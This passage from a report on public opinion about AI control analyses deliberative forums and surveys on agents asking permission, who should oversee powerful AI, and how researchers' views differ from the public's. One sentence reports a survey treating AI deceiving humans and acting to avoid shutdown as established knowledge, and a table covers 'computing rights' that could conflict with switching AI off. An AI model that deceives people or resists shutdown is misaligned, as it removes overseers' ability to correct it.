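Belgium held a similar panel in 2024 (Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, 2024). Ireland held a smaller citizens' jury on AI in health care (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also run deliberative polls on AI agents, and one on American AI regulation, which it describes in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

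The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that seeks public input on AI, runs the Global Dialogues. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives findings from the sixth round. It describes people answering questions but mentions no briefing, expert session or second survey, so the results are best read as those of an ordinary survey rather than a deliberation.

| Exercise | Participants | Where | Kind |
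|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | deliberative poll |
| Belgian citizens' panel, February–April 2024 | 60 | Belgium | citizens' assembly |
| Irish jury on AI in health care, September–December 2024 | 24 | Ireland | small citizens' assembly |
| Meta and Stanford on AI agents, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | deliberative poll |
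| Stanford on AI regulation, October 2025 | 254 | US, including 52 people in a Colorado sample | deliberative poll |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 | US, India | deliberative poll |
| EPFL assembly, November 2025 | 40 | French-speaking Switzerland | citizens' assembly |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | over 1,000 | several world regions | survey |

Small samples are a bigger problem for the polls than for the assemblies, because a poll's result is a percentage. Even if Colorado's 52 participants had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about ±14 points. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the margin would be around ±4 points overall and ±6 for each country, if half the participants came from each.

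### People warmed to AI

In all four countries of the 2023 forum, more participants thought AI had a positive impact after the discussions than before. More of them had also used a chatbot by then.

| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Has used a chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
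| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

These changes are modest. Among the 393 American participants, a rise of 4.6 points means about 18 more people held a positive view at the end than at the start, ignoring the weights. More than 18 may have changed their minds, since some could have moved the other way.

It isn't clear that arguments changed their minds, either. In every country, the share who had used a chatbot rose by more than the share with a positive view of AI. Some participants may have tried ChatGPT at home and liked it. This makes little difference to someone who wants to know what people think once they are familiar with AI, but it means the result can't all be credited to the quality of the discussion.

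The briefings don't seem to have simply made people more favourable to Meta's products, since participants also learned about AI's faults. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. But Brazilians became seven points less likely to agree that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically.

Thirty-nine of the 40 Swiss members filled in a questionnaire at the end, and on average they too reported a better opinion of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, though EPFL mentions no control group. People who think better of AI might ask for less control over it.

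### Agents that ask before they act

The clearest evidence comes from forums on AI agents. In 2024, participants in five countries discussed nineteen proposals, while another 1,033 people served as a control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the centre that houses the lab, reports that after deliberating, fewer people agreed with one objection to AI autonomy, that more proactive agents are intrusive.

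But the participants attached conditions. They were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks by itself if it didn't make clear what it was doing. They preferred to actively choose whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, rather than have memory switched on by default or be asked only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

A year later, the Industry-Wide Forum, which involved six companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, considered riskier tasks for AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the deliberation they became open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent finalised it. For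 example, an agent that had found a cheaper insurance policy would have to ask before cancelling the old one and paying for the new one.

The argument that a person could still say no before anything became final seems to have persuaded them. Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives percentages from the first and second surveys on this question, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds. It may be that few did. Someone asked in a first survey whether an agent should handle their insurance might say no because they imagine one that acts alone, and later say yes to an agent that asks first, while their opinion stays the same.

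The Global Dialogues support this second reading. About eight in ten participants, who hadn't spent a weekend discussing the issue, preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this made the systems slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error. The two exercises aren't fully independent, because the Collective Intelligence Project passed its findings to the forum and helped check the forum's briefing materials. Still, the wish to give final approval was evidently common before anyone deliberated.

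Meta describes participants as "more open to agent autonomy" when they had safeguards such as final approval, which is a generous description. Participants agreed to use agents for more things without agreeing to let them make more decisions. An agent that prepares a payment and waits for a person to confirm it saves the person some work, but the person still makes the decision. On the four-step scale that the Swiss researchers used for loans and diagnoses, this is AI assisting a human.

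### Who wrote the questions?

The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" to users, not whether they should, though participants could rate particular proposals badly. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concluded that the public in these countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", and mentioned "personal superintelligence on the horizon". The participants had discussed memory, emotional cues and clarifying questions, so their answers provide very little evidence about whether they want superintelligence of any kind.

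Stanford's summary of the same forum leads with transparency, consent and privacy, while Meta's account leads with support for personalisation. Both fit the findings, since people supported personalisation on the condition that they could control it. But journalists who each read only one account could write rather different stories.

Meta also chose the countries for the 2023 forum. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that this kind of dependence is also the main weakness of citizens' assemblies. According to the paper, sponsors and organising committees pick the experts and set the priorities, and assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions they were given. Outside reviewers can help with part of this. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, helped check the Industry-Wide Forum's briefings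 for balance and accuracy. But even a balanced briefing on how agents should ask for approval leaves out whether companies should build those agents.

The Swiss organisers gave members more freedom by letting them choose the issues. But Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the centre that hosted and partly funded the assembly, gave the introductory talk, and one of the 20 proposals asked for lasting funding for AI research at places such as EPFL. The host may not have influenced that proposal. In the survey before the assembly, far more people trusted universities than technology companies to develop AI responsibly (57% to 10%), so members may already have held that view. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though they would have found it hard to notice an argument that no speaker had raised.

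### What the assemblies wanted

The Belgian panel met over three weekends and named two foundations for developing AI, human contact and keeping a "human in the loop", which means that a person takes part in AI's decisions or can step in. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the firm that helped to run the panel, reports that members wanted stricter rules than the European Union's AI Act on deepfakes and on the human role in decisions, even after learning about the Act. This is the best evidence that deliberation can leave people wanting more control than the law requires, though the members may already have wanted it when they arrived.

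The panel's members also wanted people in every profession to keep enough basic knowledge to take over if an AI system failed, for example in a cyberattack or a power cut. Pollsters rarely ask about this, but it matters a great deal to human oversight. A doctor who has let an AI read every scan for ten years may no longer have the skill to know when to overrule it, even if she still has the authority.

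In Ireland, the 24 jurors based their 25 recommendations on the belief that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans". The Swiss assembly used the phrase "good servant, bad master". Its members opposed AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on AI systems' ability to decide on their own. They also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI.

None of the 20 Swiss proposals contains such a limit, however. The closest is a law with an independent body to check that AI meets ethical standards. The call for limits appears in the report's preamble, which the organisers based on members' spontaneous remarks at the end. Nobody had offered members the statement to agree with, so it is good evidence of what was on their minds, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have agreed to as a policy, since they never had to say which decisions the limit would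 cover. *AI, good servant, bad master*, an EPFL AI Center news article about the report, gives a milder version, in which members object to autonomous decisions that weaken individual choice or create dependency. That would still allow many other autonomous decisions.

The proposals they did agree on include a federal AI office, retraining for people who lose their jobs, labels for human-made work and more money for local sports clubs and theatre. Perhaps these were easier to write in a day than a rule on autonomous decisions, which a group in which no one had tried to build or regulate such systems might reasonably have left to someone else. The omission doesn't seem to reflect a lack of public concern, since 40% of respondents to the earlier survey had made preventing uncontrolled AI one of their top two priorities.

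Groups can reach different conclusions after deliberating. The Swiss members urged people to avoid humanising AI, whereas participants in the 2024 forum favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The groups lived in different countries and had different briefings, and either could explain the disagreement.

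The groups were closer on control. Most ended up fairly positive about AI, and none asked to end human control. Deliberation seems mainly to have made their demands for control more specific, rather than stronger or weaker. People who might have told a pollster that humans must stay in charge now asked for approval before a payment goes through, a record of what an agent has done, or professionals who can still work without AI. This conclusion covers chatbots, agents and AI at work, so it doesn't show what people would think about superintelligence after similar deliberation.

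### Everyone who wasn't in the room

The Belgian members wrote that their vision "accurately reflects the attitudes of all citizens toward AI", but sixty people can't know what all citizens think. They had also spent three weekends learning things that other Belgians hadn't, which is the purpose of a panel but makes its members less typical of the public by the end. They noticed this themselves, and complained that citizens knew little about how fast AI was developing and that the Belgian media had shown little interest in the panel.

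This gap may matter less for human control than for other subjects, because the assemblies' general position is already popular, at least among Americans. If an assembly had supported letting AI decide parole cases, its members would have had to explain their conclusion much more.

### Did anything change?

Meta said after the 2024 forum that it would disclose more about what it does with the results, and Stanford's lab planned calls to tell past participants about the company's response. On its list of forums, Meta again says it will post periodic updates on how they affect its decisions. Its pages on the 2024 and 2025 forums, both updated in March 2026, summarise the findings but don't name a product or rule that changed because of them. The forums may still have influenced Meta's staff. But if a future Meta agent asks before paying a bill, nobody outside the company will know whether Meta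 added that step because of the forum or would have added it anyway on its lawyers' advice.

Publishing the results at least lets others use them. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) says Meta released the chatbot forum's results for this reason. Outsiders can also compare what participants asked for with what the company later sells.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution for AI, according to Tech Policy Press. The constitution is a written set of the public's principles that a company can use to train a model. This gives the public a more direct way to affect a model's behaviour than a report that managers are free to ignore, although the company still decides whether to train on the principles.

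Governments are just as free to ignore the advice they asked for. Belgium's foreign ministry said that the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government. But negotiators had already finished the AI Act, so the panel's wish for a stronger human role came too late to affect it. The members seem to have foreseen that their work might be ignored, since one of their four opening requests was that somebody follow up on it.

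In 2026 several groups asked for something more permanent or more ambitious. In June, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a standing assembly in Britain from an assembly of stakeholders, not randomly chosen citizens.

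The boldest proposal is a global assembly on the pace of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, argues that each company and country might slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. Companies have promised to let independent evaluators in, but evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly independent of both companies and governments. Even if it couldn't make a slowdown legitimate, it would ask ordinary people how fast AI should develop. The forums with Meta asked them how chatbots and agents should behave, and left the speed of development to the companies.

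## Which humans do people want in control?

Someone who wants humans to control AI may be thinking of the company that built it, a government, an international body or the person using it. Pollsters who ask about human control rarely ask which of these people mean. The question matters a great deal to the roughly half of Americans who worry more about misuse of AI than about autonomous agents.

### Who should run the most powerful AI?

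In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) put this question directly to 2,000 US adults on a survey panel run by their employer, the research organisation RAND. They first asked how important it was for a "responsible entity" to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale from 0 to 10, 78% chose 6 or higher and 48% chose 10. But a "responsible entity" is hard to object to, and the question gave both the US government and a non-profit as examples.

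They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Respondents picked one answer from a list in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

"None of the above" was the most common answer. The multinational and public-private partnerships came next, and together they drew more than half of the people who chose another answer. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

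This ranking implies that more than a fifth of the sample chose "none of the above". If N is that share, each partnership got less than N, so the two together got less than 2N. They also got more than half of the remaining 1 − N, so 2N > (1 − N)/2, which means N > 1/5.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, since the list had no "not sure" option. But some people who chose it may have been sure that they trusted nobody on the list. People who haven't thought about the question might come to support a well-designed regulator after hearing about it, but those who distrust every candidate probably wouldn't.

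The question was also about who should run AI, not who should oversee those running it. A respondent who wanted companies to run AI and the government to inspect them, as with airlines, could give only half of that answer. The results are therefore better evidence of who people want to run AI than of who they want to regulate it.

The researchers also estimated how people's other views affected their choice, holding sex, age and income constant. The table, calculated from their published coefficients, shows how the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above" change when a person's rating on another question rises by five points. A figure of 2 means the odds double.

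| Choice | Monitoring AI is important | US leadership in AI is important | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 (could be chance) |
| Public-private partnership | 1.1 (could be chance) | 3.5 | 1.2 (could be chance) |
| US government | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Private firms | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

People who cared more about monitoring leaned towards a multinational partnership and away from private firms. Those more worried about China leaned towards the US government and private firms. Many Americans have both concerns, so they have reasons to favour different controllers. People who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose any of the four options, perhaps because they are more likely to have an opinion at all.

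### Companies and politicians

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% said they had no trust in these leaders, 29% said "not so much," 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

People don't trust politicians much more. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, but 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Even those who picked a party may not have had much confidence in it, since they only had to trust it more than the other one.

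Voters are also divided over who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). About one in ten wanted no regulation.

The division partly reflects the options people were given. Congress and the president both belong to the federal government, and together they got 35%. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a few months later whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. Some people who would accept a federal agency may also be put off by "Congress".

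In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 54% of voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, while 51% wanted this for the federal government and 39% for state governments. Voters rated each group separately, so they could support a large role for more than one. Holding a group responsible doesn't necessarily mean trusting it, since a voter might hold a company responsible for preventing harm because she expects it to cause some.

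Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, finds far more trust. The table shows how many people trusted each group to ensure proper guardrails, combining results from Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) and its next survey, *AI Governance*.

| Group | September 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 71% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 61% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 51% |
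| Elected officials | 35% | 37% |

The 61% for technology companies is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 24% for their leaders. People may think of useful products when asked about a company and of a few billionaires when asked about its leaders. Fathom's respondents also seem unusually enthusiastic about AI. In the early 2026 survey, 40% were excited about it and 23% concerned, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Pew Research Center found far more concern than excitement a few months later.

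The levels in Fathom's table are therefore probably too high. The increases are also suspicious, since trust in experts, companies and federal agencies rose by 9 to 15 points in about five months. A change in who took the survey or how Fathom asked the question seems more likely than a sudden rise in trust in all three.

The order may be more reliable, at least for companies and the federal government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of people who say a group can't be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who say it can. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. The companies' score was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

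People can trust companies more than the government and still fear companies more. In June 2026, 52% of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the opposite, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, the figures were 35% and 58%. Perceived competence could explain both attitudes. Someone who thinks companies understand AI and officials don't may expect companies to build better guardrails, but also to be more dangerous if they choose not to.

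### When a company and the government disagree

In February 2026, the US Department of War threatened to penalise Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its AI. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) asked 1,976 adults about the dispute while it was going on.

Fifty-three percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, including by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. But when asked whom they trusted on AI decisions, only 14% of the same people named AI companies, the same share as named the military. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, and 25% weren't sure.

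Many people must therefore have sided with companies without trusting them most. This makes sense if they saw the company's limits as a veto. A company that refuses to let the government use its AI for surveillance blocks one use of power without governing anyone itself. Someone who trusts neither side might want each to be able to stop the other.

The survey doesn't prove that people want such a balance. It named two of the least popular uses of AI, and companies might have had less support for refusing to help the army plan flood relief. Most respondents (56%) had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Opinion also divided by party, with 54% of Republicans but only 28% of Democrats in favour of using emergency laws to force companies to comply.

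Still, a public that distrusts everyone doesn't have to leave AI uncontrolled. Pollsters usually ask about trust in one institution at a time, or ask people to pick a favourite, as if a single body had to hold all the power. Courts, legislatures and newspapers can check one another even when people have little faith in any of them. A person could have little trust in federal agencies and still prefer a company that the agencies inspect to one that nobody inspects.

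People don't seem to trust government and industry more when they work together. In Fathom's 2025 survey, 43% were confident that the two could cooperate on guardrails and 47% weren't. Public-private partnerships were among the favourites in the RAND study, but people there only had to prefer them to the alternatives.

### Governments at home and abroad

Distrust of government is less widespread outside the United States. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared 25 countries and found that a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while a median of 32% didn't. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

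The same survey asked about three possible regulators beyond people's own countries. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports the results.

| Regulator | Trust it (median) | Don't trust it (median) | Americans who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

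Americans trusted the European Union about as much as their own country. This probably reflects their opinion of the US government more than their knowledge of European law.

People were much more likely to trust a power to regulate AI if they had a favourable view of it in general. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats.

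Much of this trust could therefore change after an election, even if the rules on AI stayed the same. The two powers people trust least, the United States and China, are also home to the companies that build the most capable models. This complicates international regulation, because a treaty that left out either country would fail to control much of the most advanced AI.

### Independent of whom?

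Independent bodies look like a way out of this difficulty. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults wanted independent safety standards, even if that meant moving more slowly, and 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. At least 60% must therefore have held both views. The two fit together, since people have more reason to want outside standards for a company they don't trust.

But the word "independent" only rules out some people as writers of the standards. Someone still has to choose the experts, pay them and punish companies that fail to meet the standards. If the government does this, people who distrust the government may distrust the experts too. If companies pay the experts, they may be too lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks paid the independent credit-rating agencies that rated their securities.

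Independent experts also have an advantage in polls because they have no record of overseeing AI, so nobody resents them for banning a product they liked or missing a disaster. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, treats people's trust in experts as a clear direction for policy. But that trust could equally be the approval people give to any institution they can imagine however they like.

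The European Union is a well-known international body that already regulates AI, and opinions of it follow familiar political lines. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted it to do this, compared with 61% on the right. A new global AI regulator might start with broad support and then divide people in much the same way after its first controversial decision.

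Unfamiliarity can't easily explain all of the support for independent bodies, though. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the most popular choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Bryson Gillette also tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. High scorers ranked international scientific organisations first and independent ones second, while low scorers ranked technology companies first. If ignorance were behind the preference for scientific bodies, low scorers should have liked them most.

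One weakness of that test is that it gave people points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down, so the high scorers included people who had heard alarming things about AI. Those who claimed the most experience with AI, such as frequent users and people in the tech industry, were more open to a role for companies. People who know about AI also don't necessarily know how international organisations work. Among high scorers, 26% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about 20% of all adults.

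### The price of an international regulator

Americans are less likely to support international cooperation on AI if it means the United States must give up control. According to Fathom, 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as humans at most mental tasks) until people understood the risks better. Axios reports that only 47% supported international cooperation, falling to 34% if the United States had to cede control. When Fathom made people choose, 49% preferred international coordination and 41% preferred full US control.

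Fox News found an even closer split in May 2026, with 51% of voters favouring coordination with other countries on AI regulation and 49% favouring acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. But in an earlier Gallup survey, only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work on AI alone when the other options were working with a small or large group of allies. "Other countries" could include China, while "allies" presumably doesn't, so many Republicans may object more to the likely partners than to cooperation itself.

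People can want America to lead in AI and still be willing to cooperate with other countries. Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. Yet in the Fox News poll, older voters preferred coordination by 54% to 45%, while voters under 30 were almost evenly divided. In the RAND study too, people who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", perhaps because they want America to lead the partnership.

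An international body that only published advice would require little sacrifice from Americans, but it couldn't stop a company from building a system the body considered unsafe. To give it the authority to stop American companies, the United States would have to cede some control, which only about a third of Americans supported.

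## How do AI researchers and AI companies differ from the public?

AI researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does. It is harder to tell whether the two groups also differ on controlling it, because most surveys cover only one of them. One pollster might ask voters whether extinction is "likely" while another asks computer scientists for a percentage, and one answer can't be converted into the other. In two studies, both groups answered the same questions.

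### The same questions to both groups

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed a probability panel of US adults in August 2024, and also surveyed AI experts. The samples included 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, according to eWeek. The last row of the table comes from *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence's Future Impact*, a summary of the report by the news aggregator Briefly.

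| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but about equally likely to want more control over it. The two-point gap on control is too small to show a real difference, since the margin of error on it would be about ±3.4 points even if both groups were simple random samples of this size. Only 15% of experts were mainly concerned about AI, so at least 42% of experts wanted more control without being mainly concerned. That counts against the idea that people want control only because they fear AI or don't understand it.

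But the question was about personal control, so it doesn't show that the two groups agree about who should direct superintelligence. Pew Research Center (2025) found that both groups also worried that regulation would fall short.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked more directly whether some kinds of AI should exist. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. They asked about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives and feels, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Each person rated seven of fourteen statements about risks, benefits, and what developers and governments should do, so roughly 410 adults and 290 researchers rated each statement.

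| Statement about AI with subjective experience | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |
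| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |

More adults agreed than disagreed that developers should never build such AI, whereas most researchers disagreed. But more adults opposed a government ban than supported one, so some apparently wanted developers to hold back without a law forcing them to.

The public and AI researchers made similar forecasts about when AI that can feel might exist, with no significant difference overall. The median member of the public gave it a 30% chance of existing by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100, while the median researcher gave it 25% and 70%. So a belief that such AI was closer doesn't explain the public's greater caution.

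Members of the public were 13 points more likely to think such machines would be more dangerous, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either, because they were 24 points more likely to say developers should never build them. Even if the additional 13 percent all opposed building them because of the danger, about 11 points would remain unexplained. This is a rough calculation, since people who agreed that the danger was greater may have differed widely on how much greater.

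Both groups were least supportive of autonomy, political rights and "computing rights" (such as access to energy and room for self-development) for AI systems with feelings. But the public was less strict about computing rights, which 49% supported, compared with 35% of researchers. A right to energy is hard to reconcile with people's ability to switch a system off, though probably few respondents noticed this.

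Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge or a therapist, while most researchers didn't. This may help explain why Americans expect AI judges to improve so little over the next ten years. If they think judging requires subjective experience, they wouldn't expect better reasoning alone to make AI much better at it.

### How worried are researchers?

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (around 14%) took part. It gave different respondents differently worded questions on the same topic. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321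 researchers who got this version.

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. For example, if 80% of researchers had answered 5% and the other 20% had answered 61%, the mean would be 16.2%. The same survey can therefore be summarized as "AI researchers think there is a one in six chance of disaster" or "the typical researcher thinks there is a one in twenty chance." Either risk would be alarming in another field, such as aviation.

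Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others who found the risk far-fetched also declined, the published numbers are too high. Results can vary widely depending on who answers. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard got nearly the same question, and before the event their median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers.

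Researchers looked much calmer in a survey that let them write their own answers. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the survey asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Few focused on an existential threat.

This is consistent with the 5% median. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, because she sees them every week. But when Public First polled people in 15 countries in 2026, loss of human control was one of their most common fears. The public may have been thinking about it more than the average researcher. However, the UCL survey came first, and a lot happened between the two.

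In a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) reported, four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. Just over half thought AI research would inevitably lead to AI that matched humans at most tasks.

AI researchers now seem to favour caution more than they did before. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Part of the increase could be due to who answered. If the response rate was like that of the 2023 survey, six out of seven invited researchers did not answer, and worried researchers may have been keener to reply after a summer of security breaches and public warnings.

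Researchers in the 2023 survey said which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The table compares their answers with the public's in the Public First poll from the same year.

| Preferred pace in 2023 | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 33% |
| About the current pace | 27% | 39% |
| Faster | 38% | 11% |

Researchers and the public differed mainly over whether to speed up AI development. About a third of each group wanted to slow down, but researchers were more than three times as likely to want to speed up. By autumn 2026, 55% of US adults in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, close to the "more than half" of researchers in Sandle's article. Opinions on pace have probably converged, and this is the only gap that has clearly narrowed. The widest gap was over whether AI will be good for the country, but nobody seems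 to have repeated Pew's comparison since 2024.

### Experts who don't build AI

Foreign-policy specialists have less to gain from AI than the people who build it, and they worry more about who will control it than about whether it can be controlled. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations published *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, which asked them what the world would look like in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. Almost 70% thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors, and 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over governments.

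More than 70% of the experts thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for governments to regulate AI properly. They also thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules. The public is less keen on that route, since only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI.

American national-security leaders had a similar view of the danger. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared how likely these leaders thought an AI-induced catastrophe was with the level of risk at which they would stop pushing for US leadership in AI. 61% thought the risk had already reached or passed that level. They answered before the summer's security breaches. Most American voters also prefer stricter rules to keeping ahead of China, so the leaders and the voters may be closer to each other than either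 is to President Trump.

MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study of 272 international experts on AI risks, in which the experts answered questions, saw a summary of the group's answers, and could then revise their own. The group rated catastrophic risks from AI far above the levels people normally tolerate from a technology. This method reduces the influence of any one outspoken person, but the results still depend on whom the organisers invited.

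### What the companies want

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about automating AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI's abilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. By September, the statement had 1,386 signatories.

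The AI employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. In September, by contrast, 77% of US adults told Quinnipiac that companies should slow or stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

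The petition's wording allowed both people who wanted to slow down immediately and people who only wanted the option to sign, and the signatories' comments show a range of views. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought people had to coordinate to slow the race if they were to survive. John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The petition records only who agreed, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the companies' staff would have refused.

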